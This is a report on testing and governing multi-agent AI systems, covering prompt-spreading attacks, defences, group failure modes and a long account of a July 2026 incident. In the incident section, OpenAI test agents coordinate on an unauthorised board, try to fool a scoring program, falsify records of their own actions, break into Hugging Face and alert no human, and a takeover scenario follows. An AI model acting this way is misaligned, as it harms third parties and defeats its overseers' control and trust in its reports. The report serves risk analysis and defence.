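Older trading programs have reacted to false information in real markets. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered soon after the denial. Programs that trade on news headlines probably contributed, though it is unclear how much. Navinder Sarao's fake orders are another example, since other traders' programs could treat them as real demand.

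Evidence from real use is thinner for agents built on language models. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook and found several attempts to start self-spreading messages, but no sign that any had been very successful. Their own texts also failed on a local copy of the site, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. One text had moderate success, but it relied partly on a conventional malicious program. They note that an attacker could simply flood such a site with posts. These findings cover only self-spreading messages on one site, so they don't show whether anyone has used planted text to shift a price or ranking elsewhere.

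### What the defences achieve and cost

Xie and colleagues compared several defences against the same planted claims. The simplest has each agent check its own work. A message filter checks whole messages between agents. A route guard blocks handoffs its rules do not allow, which is similar to giving agents narrow permissions. The researchers' own system tracks the source of each claim. It splits messages into claims, compares them with claims it has confirmed, and sends contradictions back for correction.

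| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Results free of it and usable | Tokens in a successful run | Time in a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 seconds |
| Route guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 seconds |
| Source tracking, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Source tracking, selective | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
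| Source tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The filter and the route guard often kept out the false claim by preventing the agents from finishing the job. Their use of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, looks low because the table counts only successful runs. If failed runs use as many tokens, the filter uses about 180,000 per usable result (19,902 / 0.11), compared with about 24,000 for light source tracking.

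Selective tracking looks like the best compromise between accuracy and token use for many systems. It fully verifies uncertain claims only when they come from central agents, and it came within 2 percentage points of strict tracking while using about half the tokens. But the researchers built the knowledge base used for verification, and a company may have no equally good reference for its own work. The system also has to act on the errors it detects. When the researchers turned off blocking and correction, only 3% of results were free of the false claim, although the system still used about 35,000 tokens per run.

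Labels can help agents distinguish other agents' messages from a user's instructions. Lee and Tiwari found that adding the sender's name to each message reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through once the researchers adapted the attack. Using both measures together stopped every attack the researchers tried. Since an attacker can adapt again, a company should test its defence against someone who knows how it works.

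A short warning takes far fewer resources than source tracking. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions, and it stopped almost all spread, even when the researchers bred new texts to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded affected ones to remove the text. Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning about unreliable information recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when agents voted, with no significant loss when the information was true. Warnings work less well on agents that profit from misbehaving. Huang and colleagues found that warnings often failed to stop agents from exploiting others. A warning can therefore make a buyer's agent more careful but may not stop a seller's agent from acting dishonestly.

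A marketplace could stop the spread without protecting every agent. If each affected agent passes the problem to an average of 1.6 others, and warned agents are immune and evenly distributed, warning 37.5% of agents lowers that average to 1 (1.6 × 0.625 = 1). Warning any more makes the problem shrink. With 8 contacts per agent and the 55% rate from Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, the average is 4.4 and the threshold is 77%. One company cannot add warnings to other companies' agents, so the marketplace would have to require the warning for entry.

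There is less evidence on narrow permissions. They can limit the damage an affected agent does, but Lee and Tiwari's data-theft test shows that dividing permissions among agents is not enough if planted text can travel between them. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions looks especially promising. The fall from 55% to 17% suggests that this would greatly reduce spread, but the agents in that comparison chose where to save the text, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The restriction would also stop agents from recording useful lessons in the file that holds those instructions. A company can measure both effects by making the file read-only in a copy of its system and rerunning the same tasks and attacks.

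## Test the whole population of agents

When a user asks GPT-4o to plan a trip to a city that shares its name with other places, it asks which one they mean. Huang and colleagues put the same model into a small travel agency, where a planner drew up the itinerary and four booking agents made the reservations. There, the planner chose a city without asking. In a similar pipeline for share trading, an agent turned an unclear request for a trade into an order to buy. Across four ambiguous requests, each run three times, the agent that received the request never asked the user to clarify it. The model was able to ask for clarification but did not do so when its role was to turn requests into instructions for other agents.

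Groups can also amplify differences that are barely visible in a single agent. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had populations of language models decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts, and added an adversarial minority that always argued for one decision. Alerts that an isolated agent judged almost identically could end very differently in a group, so testing agents individually did not predict the group's behaviour. Magistrali and Shani could, however, forecast how far a population would shift under attack from how it behaved without an adversary, and the same calibration worked for 24 and 48 agents. If this holds for other tasks, a company could estimate its exposure to such attacks without staging each one. The evidence comes from one task with two possible answers.

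In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues add that emergent failures often need time to develop, so a set of questions and answers generally cannot reveal them. Single-agent tests are still worth running first, because they take few resources and an agent that fails alone will probably also fail among other agents.

### Six ways a group can fail

The same team had earlier described what to look for when one organisation controls every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, name six failure modes and illustrate each with an invented case:

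- *Cascading reliability failure*: a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and other agents order materials, overtime and trucks to match.
- *Communication failure*: an agent at a power company reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. Another agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
- *Monoculture collapse*: five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same new scheme.
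- *Conformity bias*: a panel of agents planning a product launch falls in behind one agent's early proposal.
- *Deficient theory of mind*: agents fail to consider what other agents know or will do. One orders stock for an expected surge in demand while another raises the price by 250%, which ends the surge.
- *Mixed motives*: one agent's target is full shelves and another's is saving cash. They obstruct each other until the first splits its orders into lots of $9,999 to stay below an approval limit of $10,000.

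The last case would be especially hard to find by checking agents separately, since both agents meet their targets. The list excludes attackers and other companies' agents by design.

### Failures staged in small groups

Huang and colleagues staged 15 risks in groups of 2 to 11 agents. Five involve agents that exploit incentives, for example by colluding or misreporting. Two involve groups that follow a majority or an authority to a wrong answer. Five more involve systems that cannot adapt, because no agent asks for clarification, settles a dispute or drops an outdated plan. The remaining three are overuse of a shared resource, hidden messages, and loss of meaning when one agent hands off to another.

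The clearest result comes from five agents that worked in sequence on a patient's treatment plan. The second agent followed clinical guidelines and recommended the right plan. The third, which the researchers had instructed to act as a senior doctor with strong biases, recommended the wrong one. The final agent chose the right plan in all ten runs. The researchers then told the last two agents that the third was highly experienced but might be wrong. After that, the final agent chose the wrong plan in all ten runs, even though the fourth agent's job was to audit the process.

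Ten runs are enough to establish a difference that large, but smaller differences take more runs. In a market with three sellers, prices rose or stayed high in 1 of 5 runs with basic instructions, in 0 of 5 when the sellers were also advised to value long-term returns, and in 3 of 5 when they were given a patient personality as well. Huang and colleagues suspect that patient personalities encourage collusion. But if the personality made no difference, the three collusive runs in the last two groups would still all fall in the same group about one time in six.

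Changing the model can also change the result. In a simulated warehouse, a packing agent loses points while it waits for a slower picking agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash left its assigned role and started picking in 9 of 10 runs, while GPT-4o mini never did. These models are now old, and the researchers built each scenario to give one type of failure a chance to occur. The experiments are good evidence that such failures can arise without anyone asking for them, but they do not measure how often a company's own system would fail.

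### A procedure for the whole group

Suppose a marketplace wants to know whether the confusion over "authorised" quotes could make sellers' agents reserve far too much stock. It could test for this in seven steps:

1. **Choose the harmful outcome and its measure.** Here the measure could be stock reserved divided by stock sold. The marketplace should decide which level counts as a failure before the first run.
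2. **Model the links**, including those that nobody designed. Sellers' agents may react to each other's prices and delivery times as well as to buyers.
3. **Simulate** the market over many rounds, using the real agents with their real instructions, tools, memory and safeguards. Repeat each simulation from the same start, because the agents' choices vary by chance.
4. **Vary the mix.** Change the number of agents, their models and the share that use "authorised" to mean an order.
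5. **Add faults.** Delay messages, take a supplier offline, or insert an agent that reserves stock and never buys.
6. **Release in stages**, so that early failures affect few people.
7. **Keep measuring** the same ratio in live use, and test again after any change to a model, instruction or tool.

Reid and colleagues recommend most of these techniques. They also suggest rewording the agents' instructions without changing the meaning, since a group whose behaviour depends on the wording is unlikely to be reliable. Finally, they suggest comparing the group with a single agent or a human team on the same work. If a single agent does just as well, the company can use it alone and avoid the risks of interaction.

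### Choosing what to measure

Whether a result looks harmful can depend on the measure. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents queue for a processor. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, and processor time is cheap only for the first 20 hours. An agent that finishes a stage can do another agent a favour by moving it to the front. In four of six trials, the first agent did this for the third, which often returned the favour. When favours were free, these two tended to use up the cheap hours and complete their jobs, while the second agent could not complete its own. Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation.

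But if the agents had waited their turn, all three would have finished the first stage after 18 hours, and none would have had enough left for the second. The alliance completed two jobs, while the ordinary queue would have completed none. A company that wants as many finished jobs as possible should therefore not count the alliance as a failure, though a company that has promised equal access still should.

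A measure can also capture something other than what its name suggests. Huang and colleagues gave a false news story to seven fast news-gathering agents and three careful fact-checkers, and a summary agent accepted it in 6 of 10 runs. They attribute this to pressure from the majority. But in four of those six runs, more recorded judgements were "fake" than "true". The summary agent may have been swayed by the story's well-known sources and high view counts instead.

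Some outcomes, such as a misunderstanding between two agents, appear only in the agents' messages. Testers often have another language model read the messages, because people would take too long. Reid and colleagues advise comparing that model's readings with human readings on a sample, and repeating the check whenever the system changes. They also warn that an agent's explanation of its own action may not give the real cause, so measures should rely on what the agents did where possible.

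### Drawing the links

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents *Agentology*, a method for diagramming systems of this kind. Its structure diagrams have separate symbols for people, predictable software and unpredictable software. Different lines stand for passing on information, two-way communication and coordination through changes in the environment. The fly-book sellers' programs would be two predictable agents joined by a coordination line, since each reacted only to the other's public price. Process diagrams show events over time, with solid arrows for their order, dashed arrows for feedback and higher rows for effects on the whole system.

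Their longest example is a smart grid, a power network in which AI agents manage home batteries, pool the output of many homes and balance supply with demand. It goes from ordinary operation to a blackout:

1. Agents throughout the grid learn from experience and adapt to local conditions, and nobody coordinates them all.
2. To balance the grid without sending much data, the agents develop their own compressed signals.
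3. The grid's operators cannot read these signals. Security software also struggles, because the signals keep changing and it has no stable picture of normal traffic.
4. The agents coordinate well in familiar conditions but poorly in new ones.
5. An attacker learns the signals and sends false ones, or a small internal fault has a similar effect.
6. Cooperation between the agents collapses, and the mechanisms that protect the grid stop working.
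7. Failures spread through the power lines and the communication network that controls them, and large areas lose electricity.

Darius and colleagues constructed this scenario, and nobody has observed it. They support individual steps with research and with real blackouts, such as the one that followed a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine and affected about 225,000 households, though that attack did not involve agents with a private language. The second step is particularly uncertain for agents built on language models, because much of the research behind it concerns programs that learn to communicate through long training together. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini agents try to pass a secret number through a censor without first agreeing on a code, the agents failed in all ten runs.

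A diagram helps an assessor find feedback loops but does not show whether their effects grow. The diagram of the two booksellers would be the same if bordeebook's markup had been too small to start the spiral, so the assessor still has to measure how strongly each agent responds.

### What 300 clean runs leave possible

Suppose a simulated group completes 300 independent runs without the harmful outcome. A group that fails 1% of the time would do this in about 5% of such tests (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). At the usual 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. A good approximation for large tests is

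highest plausible failure rate = 3 / number of clean runs

Small tests rule out much less. If ten attempts to pass the secret number all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

Even a 1% failure rate would cause ten failures on average across 1,000 independent deployments, each as long as one test run. The chance of at least one failure would be 99.996% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000. Demonstrating such a low rate would take about 58,000 test runs without a failure, which few companies could afford if each run involves dozens of agents working for hours.

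Causing faults deliberately lets testers study rare failures in far fewer runs. If a supplier's agent goes offline in 1% of live runs, only about 3 of 300 ordinary test runs would include an outage. If the tester instead causes an outage in every run and the group passes all 300, it plausibly fails in at most 1% of outages. Outages would then cause failures in at most 0.01% of live runs (0.01 × 0.01). Reid and colleagues also prefer deliberate faults and attacks to endlessly repeating normal conditions. Some ordinary runs are still necessary, because testers can only cause faults that somebody has thought of.

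Runs that share a model provide less evidence than independent runs, because copies of a model tend to handle the same situation in the same way. If the model miscalculates delivery times when the clocks change, 300 runs set in May will all miss the problem. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten repeats each, and the results within each scenario have a correlation of 0.3. Ten repeats then provide only as much evidence as 2.7 independent runs, according to the formula for correlated agents. The whole test is equivalent to about 81 independent runs, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to 3.7%. A tester limited to 300 runs should therefore use more scenarios and fewer repeats.

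The 1,000 deployments may also share a model, in which case they will tend to fail at the same time. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still ten failures, but an insurer that could easily pay for ten might be unable to pay for 1,000.

### From a simulation to real use

Reid and colleagues consider simulation the main tool for testing before release, but they give several reasons why its results may not apply to real systems. Simulated agents often have fewer tools and tidier information than real ones, and the simulation may end before they have adapted to each other. Making the simulation more realistic does not necessarily help, because a more detailed simulation has more settings that the tester must match to the real system.

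To allow for this, they suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a *safety factor*, which should be larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. If the group failed in 2% of runs, a factor of 5 gives an estimate of 10% in real use. If it never failed, multiplying the observed rate would give zero however poor the simulation was, so it is better to multiply the highest plausible rate. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is about 1%, and the same factor gives an estimate of up to 5%. Reid and colleagues give no formula for the factor, so choosing it is a matter of judgement, and only experience with the real system can correct that choice.

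A company is also unlikely to be able to use a failure rate from somebody else's test. In their research agenda for AI agent societies, Lee and colleagues point out that the field still needs settings that researchers can adjust and compare, such as how many kinds of action an agent may take or how often a platform audits it. These settings affect each other. Very strict rules can suppress the behaviour researchers want to study, while very weak ones may leave the agents with little meaningful interaction. A simulation can also break down as it grows. For example, a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents may fail once many of them learn to flood the channel.

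Lee and colleagues argue that a true society of agents needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and large scale, and they find no existing system with all four. Market experiments give agents competing goals but often include only two agents. Moltbook had the scale, but there was no clear evidence that its agents had autonomy or individual objectives.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to recognise the pattern of a laboratory test and reduce emissions only while it lasted. This became public in 2015, after researchers had measured exhaust on the road. A language model may do something similar without being programmed to, since it can learn from its training data what safety tests look like. Invented company names, nearly empty mailboxes and unusually convenient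 temptations could all reveal that a situation is simulated. An agent may also behave worse in a test, if it concludes that nothing is real and takes risks it would normally avoid.

The more agents there are in a test, the more likely it is that at least one will recognise it as a test. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and it can tell the others. Testers should search the agents' messages and written reasoning for signs that they suspect a test, and report those runs separately. This search will miss agents that suspect a test but don't write it down. A stronger check is to replay a sample of real work in the simulation and compare the agents' actions with their original ones. If they follow the rules more closely in the replay, the simulation probably underestimates the risk.

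### Testing with rivals' agents

Agents under separate control are the hardest to test together, and the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues leaves them to future work. Rival firms have good reasons to refuse a joint test. It could reveal the highest price a buyer's agent will accept, or how a seller's agent reacts to a price cut. Bad results could become evidence in a lawsuit. Sellers that adjust their pricing agents together may also break competition law. A firm that pays for the test will also share much of the benefit with competitors that paid nothing.

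A firm can instead build stand-ins for its rivals' agents from public models and records of past dealings, but its results will depend heavily on guesses about how those agents work. For example, in the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, replacing one patient agent with a short-sighted one cut the overpricing by more than half.

The marketplace operator is in a better position. It can require each firm to submit its agent in a form that others can use but not inspect, run all the agents in an isolated copy of the market, and give each firm only its own results and the market's totals. Firms may still object if the operator also sells on the marketplace, as Amazon does, in which case an independent laboratory could run the test. Nobody could try every combination, since 20 firms' agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It makes sense to test the whole market as it is first,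 and then with changes to the models of one or two of the largest firms.

### Releasing the agents in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to a realistic but isolated copy, then to a limited pilot, and finally to full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage differ from those of the previous stage, the company should find out why before continuing. They warn that a pilot can hide coordination problems because people supervise it more closely than they will the finished system. Reducing supervision while the group is still small is therefore safer than reducing it while adding agents.

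A pilot can also miss interactions because the new agents rarely meet. If 5% of the agents in a marketplace are new and agents deal with each other at random, only 0.25% of deals (0.05²), or about 25 in 10,000, will be between two new agents. At full adoption, every deal will be between two new agents. The operator can avoid the problem by running the pilot in one product category where everyone uses the new agents. The failure rate there is also a useful baseline for later monitoring, as long as the operator measures it again when a supplier updates its model.

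## Apply the checks to OpenAI's agents of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

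The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness did not give access to the code. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

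### How separate agents became a group

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. It meant each agent to work alone, but the isolation failed. Some agents later falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas on a board that other agents could read. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and by the end of 13 July the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. The agents that used the board were still a small minority, at most 6% if OpenAI launched at least 20,000.

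About ten hours after the first message from the agent that started the board, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The first agent handed over its work and sent the new one a file of notes. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work to others. It issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, though its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

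The agents also made rules for shared work. An agent could use HOLD to tell others to wait or VETO to block a proposal, and a shared file could have an owner. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the rules in name only. One gave others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier proposal, then went ahead.

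Some of the agents' habits became conventions. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, but no other agent used it. Another agent apparently had the same idea independently about five hours later, and by the next day others were copying it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

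Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to try experiments that could end their runs. One agent agreed and then tried to delay for two hours. After another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds, it apparently went ahead. Many of the volunteers gave up less than it seems, because they were nearly out of budget or believed they could no longer pass, but at least one still had a very large budget.

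### Why hundreds joined the attack

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. But they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the code, and they spent most of the following days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the code.

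This false belief spread through the group, and discussion did not correct it. One likely reason is that an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it normally could not come back and report whether the answer had passed.

The agents hoped to find information about the scoring program at Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one of them gained some access, and others soon followed. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. The share among all agents was lower, about 700 of 1,200, presumably because some had stopped before the attack or started after it.

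Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
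| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, which suggests that most agents did not need an order to join. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

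Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons for continuing anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The group's rules could therefore restrain its members, but they did not stop the intrusion.

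No agent alerted a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One wrote that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

### What the investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they examined dates from 7 July or later. This excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, and what the agents did inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

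OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

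Between visits, their evidence grew from roughly 285 transcripts, covering about 30% of the relevant activity, to a final set of about 1,300, covering a little over 90%. To check the coverage, they picked 100 messages at random. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of another 6.

The investigators could not read all of this in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. The number of messages is fairly reliable, because simple text searches can count them. The figure of 700 attackers and the table of reasons are less certain, because both depend on a model's reading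 of the transcripts.

### Inventory, connections and governance

OpenAI could easily have made an inventory, because it had launched every agent itself. But it had not approved the group, and a list of separate agents would not have shown that one existed. The list would also have missed what the agents created, such as the 22 administrator accounts that responders removed on 20 July.

A map of connections would have been more useful. A board that 1,200 agents can all read and write to gives them about 1.4 million one-way links. The agents' board was on an internal service that supplied them with software, and they could post there with only the permissions for installing software. A map might have revealed this link before the tests began. Agents had also used the service as a message board since May, and an internal team had noticed, so OpenAI had direct evidence of the link by July. OpenAI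 rebuilt the service in early July for security reasons, which erased the messages, but agents were posting again within a day of the tests resuming.

One company owned every agent, so this was a case of singular governance, the tier in which control should be easiest. The case does not show what happens when principals are rivals or technical standards differ. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, and they often understood each other's terse messages with almost no context. Agents from different companies might have understood each other much less well.

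OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents but did not use it in response to the warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the software service unavailable. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its significance.

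The agents were also confused about who could authorise what. One paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. An agent, like a person, cannot delegate permission it does not have, but the first agent did not check whether the second had permission to give.

Attribution worked well inside OpenAI, where investigators could trace almost every message they sampled to the agent that sent it. It was slower between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not realize they were investigating the same incident until 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored.

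### Mechanism and testing

The incident combined a shared error about the scoring program with a cascade of agents joining the attack. As on Moltbook, it is hard to tell whether the agents influenced each other or acted alike because they share a model. Many agents did refer to their peers in their reasoning, and participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after the first successful access. But the investigators had no comparison group, because their transcripts include only agents that used the board. OpenAI could look for one among the thousands of agents that never found the board.

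Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents as a group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They concede that coordination may sometimes have distracted the agents. By 13 July, the group had still not found a general way to fool the scoring program.

Since the incident, OpenAI has built a test that measures how likely a model is to break into other systems while it takes ExploitGym. The instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products, which the July agents ran without, can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

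Making each agent 100 times less likely to misbehave may reduce the risk from a large group by a much smaller factor. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board. About 20 would start one, so at least one board would be almost certain. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one board (1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰), which other agents could then find.

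A realistic test therefore needs many agents running for days, some impossible tasks, and the same shared services as the real system. OpenAI's run in late June was close to such a test, although nobody had planned it as one. It produced a message board and a security breach, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July without having understood the message board.

### How much time there was to intervene

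The first message after the restart came at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, about two and a half days before the first breach of Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. People can act in that time if they know what is happening. OpenAI had two weeks to act, counting from the alert of 27 June.

OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, eight days after the breach. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

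The attack had mostly ended by then, partly by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but could not establish the cause. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, though some of the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Because many ordinary agents stopped along with the coordinators, the drop does not show that removing coordinators is enough to stop such a group.

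This was not an uncontrolled outcome by the strict definition. Nobody intended it, but OpenAI had seen warning signs and could have stopped the agents at any time. For Hugging Face, the outcome comes closer to meeting the definition, because it had no way to know that the agents were organising and shut them out only after they had taken some private data.

### Four interpretations

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to pass a test, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Its technical report also describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The individual behaviours were not rare, though their combination may have been. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed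 to the main model. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board.

OpenAI's remedies include stronger isolation, less internet access, and monitoring of the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule addresses the decision of 27 June most directly, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. It still works only if the monitor detects the problem and someone responds. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

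Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt. The outside investigators supply some of the missing detail. They report that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness, which makes it unlikely that the agents simply misunderstood the task.

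Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, drew the most alarming conclusion. Compared with the cheating by AI models that was publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Those agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed more of its work to AI. The 50% figure is an impression, and the later steps are predictions. The agents in July were also mostly trying to fool an automated scoring program and rarely wrote about deceiving people. Cotra accepts this, but warns that a future group that did focus on deceiving people might leave much less evidence.

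In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents behaved like a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm of ants or a flock of birds, each animal reacts to its neighbours. A tribe has shared norms, members who make sacrifices for the group, and institutions that outlast any one member. The vetoes, the volunteers and the founder's notes to its successor all fit this description. Morris also considers the behaviour spontaneous, which is harder to accept because OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents in authorised settings. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. If so, OpenAI can influence this behaviour by changing the training, which would be much harder with a human tribe.

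In the Techdirt article, Glyn Moody argues that calling such agents "rogue" treats them as people and obscures other important issues. The evidence from July supports much of this objection. The agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, and "rogue" draws attention away from the impossible tasks, the missing monitoring and the decision not to stop the June run. But the behaviour should not be described as an ordinary software fault either, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and continued, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help the others.

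## Set limits and choose who enforces them

A limit works only if someone has the authority to impose it on the agents concerned. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI could have stopped its agents by ending the test, while Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems. Reid and colleagues find that controls move further from the deployer's reach as agents from more organisations interact.

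| Who acts | What they can do | Where their reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Narrow permissions, cap spending and speed, use several models, decline to connect | Other companies' agents |
| Platform | Require identification, delay or batch actions, watch totals, halt activity | Deals made elsewhere |
| Government | Require incident reports and joint tests, share incident data, impose penalties | Its borders, and anything that is over within minutes |

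### Caps on speed, spending and permissions

Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a second and its supervisor needs a minute to respond to a problem. By then the agent has taken another 600 actions. If it must stop for approval after every 20, at most 20 can go wrong before someone looks. But if each approval takes a minute, a job of 600 actions takes 30 minutes instead of one, because the agent spends 29 minutes waiting. The supervisor has three seconds to check each action and no time to supervise a second agent.

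Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse takes much less time. If 1 action in 100 is hard to reverse, the same job stops six times and takes seven minutes. But harm can also build up from actions that are each easy to reverse, such as hundreds of small price changes.

When a cap applies to each agent separately, the group's total still grows with the number of agents. If each agent can take 20 actions without approval, 1,000 agents can take 20,000, and 500 agents with $100 each can spend $50,000 on the same product. A deployer therefore also needs a cap on the total, which should cover a period such as a day because an agent can get around a limit on single purchases by splitting an order.

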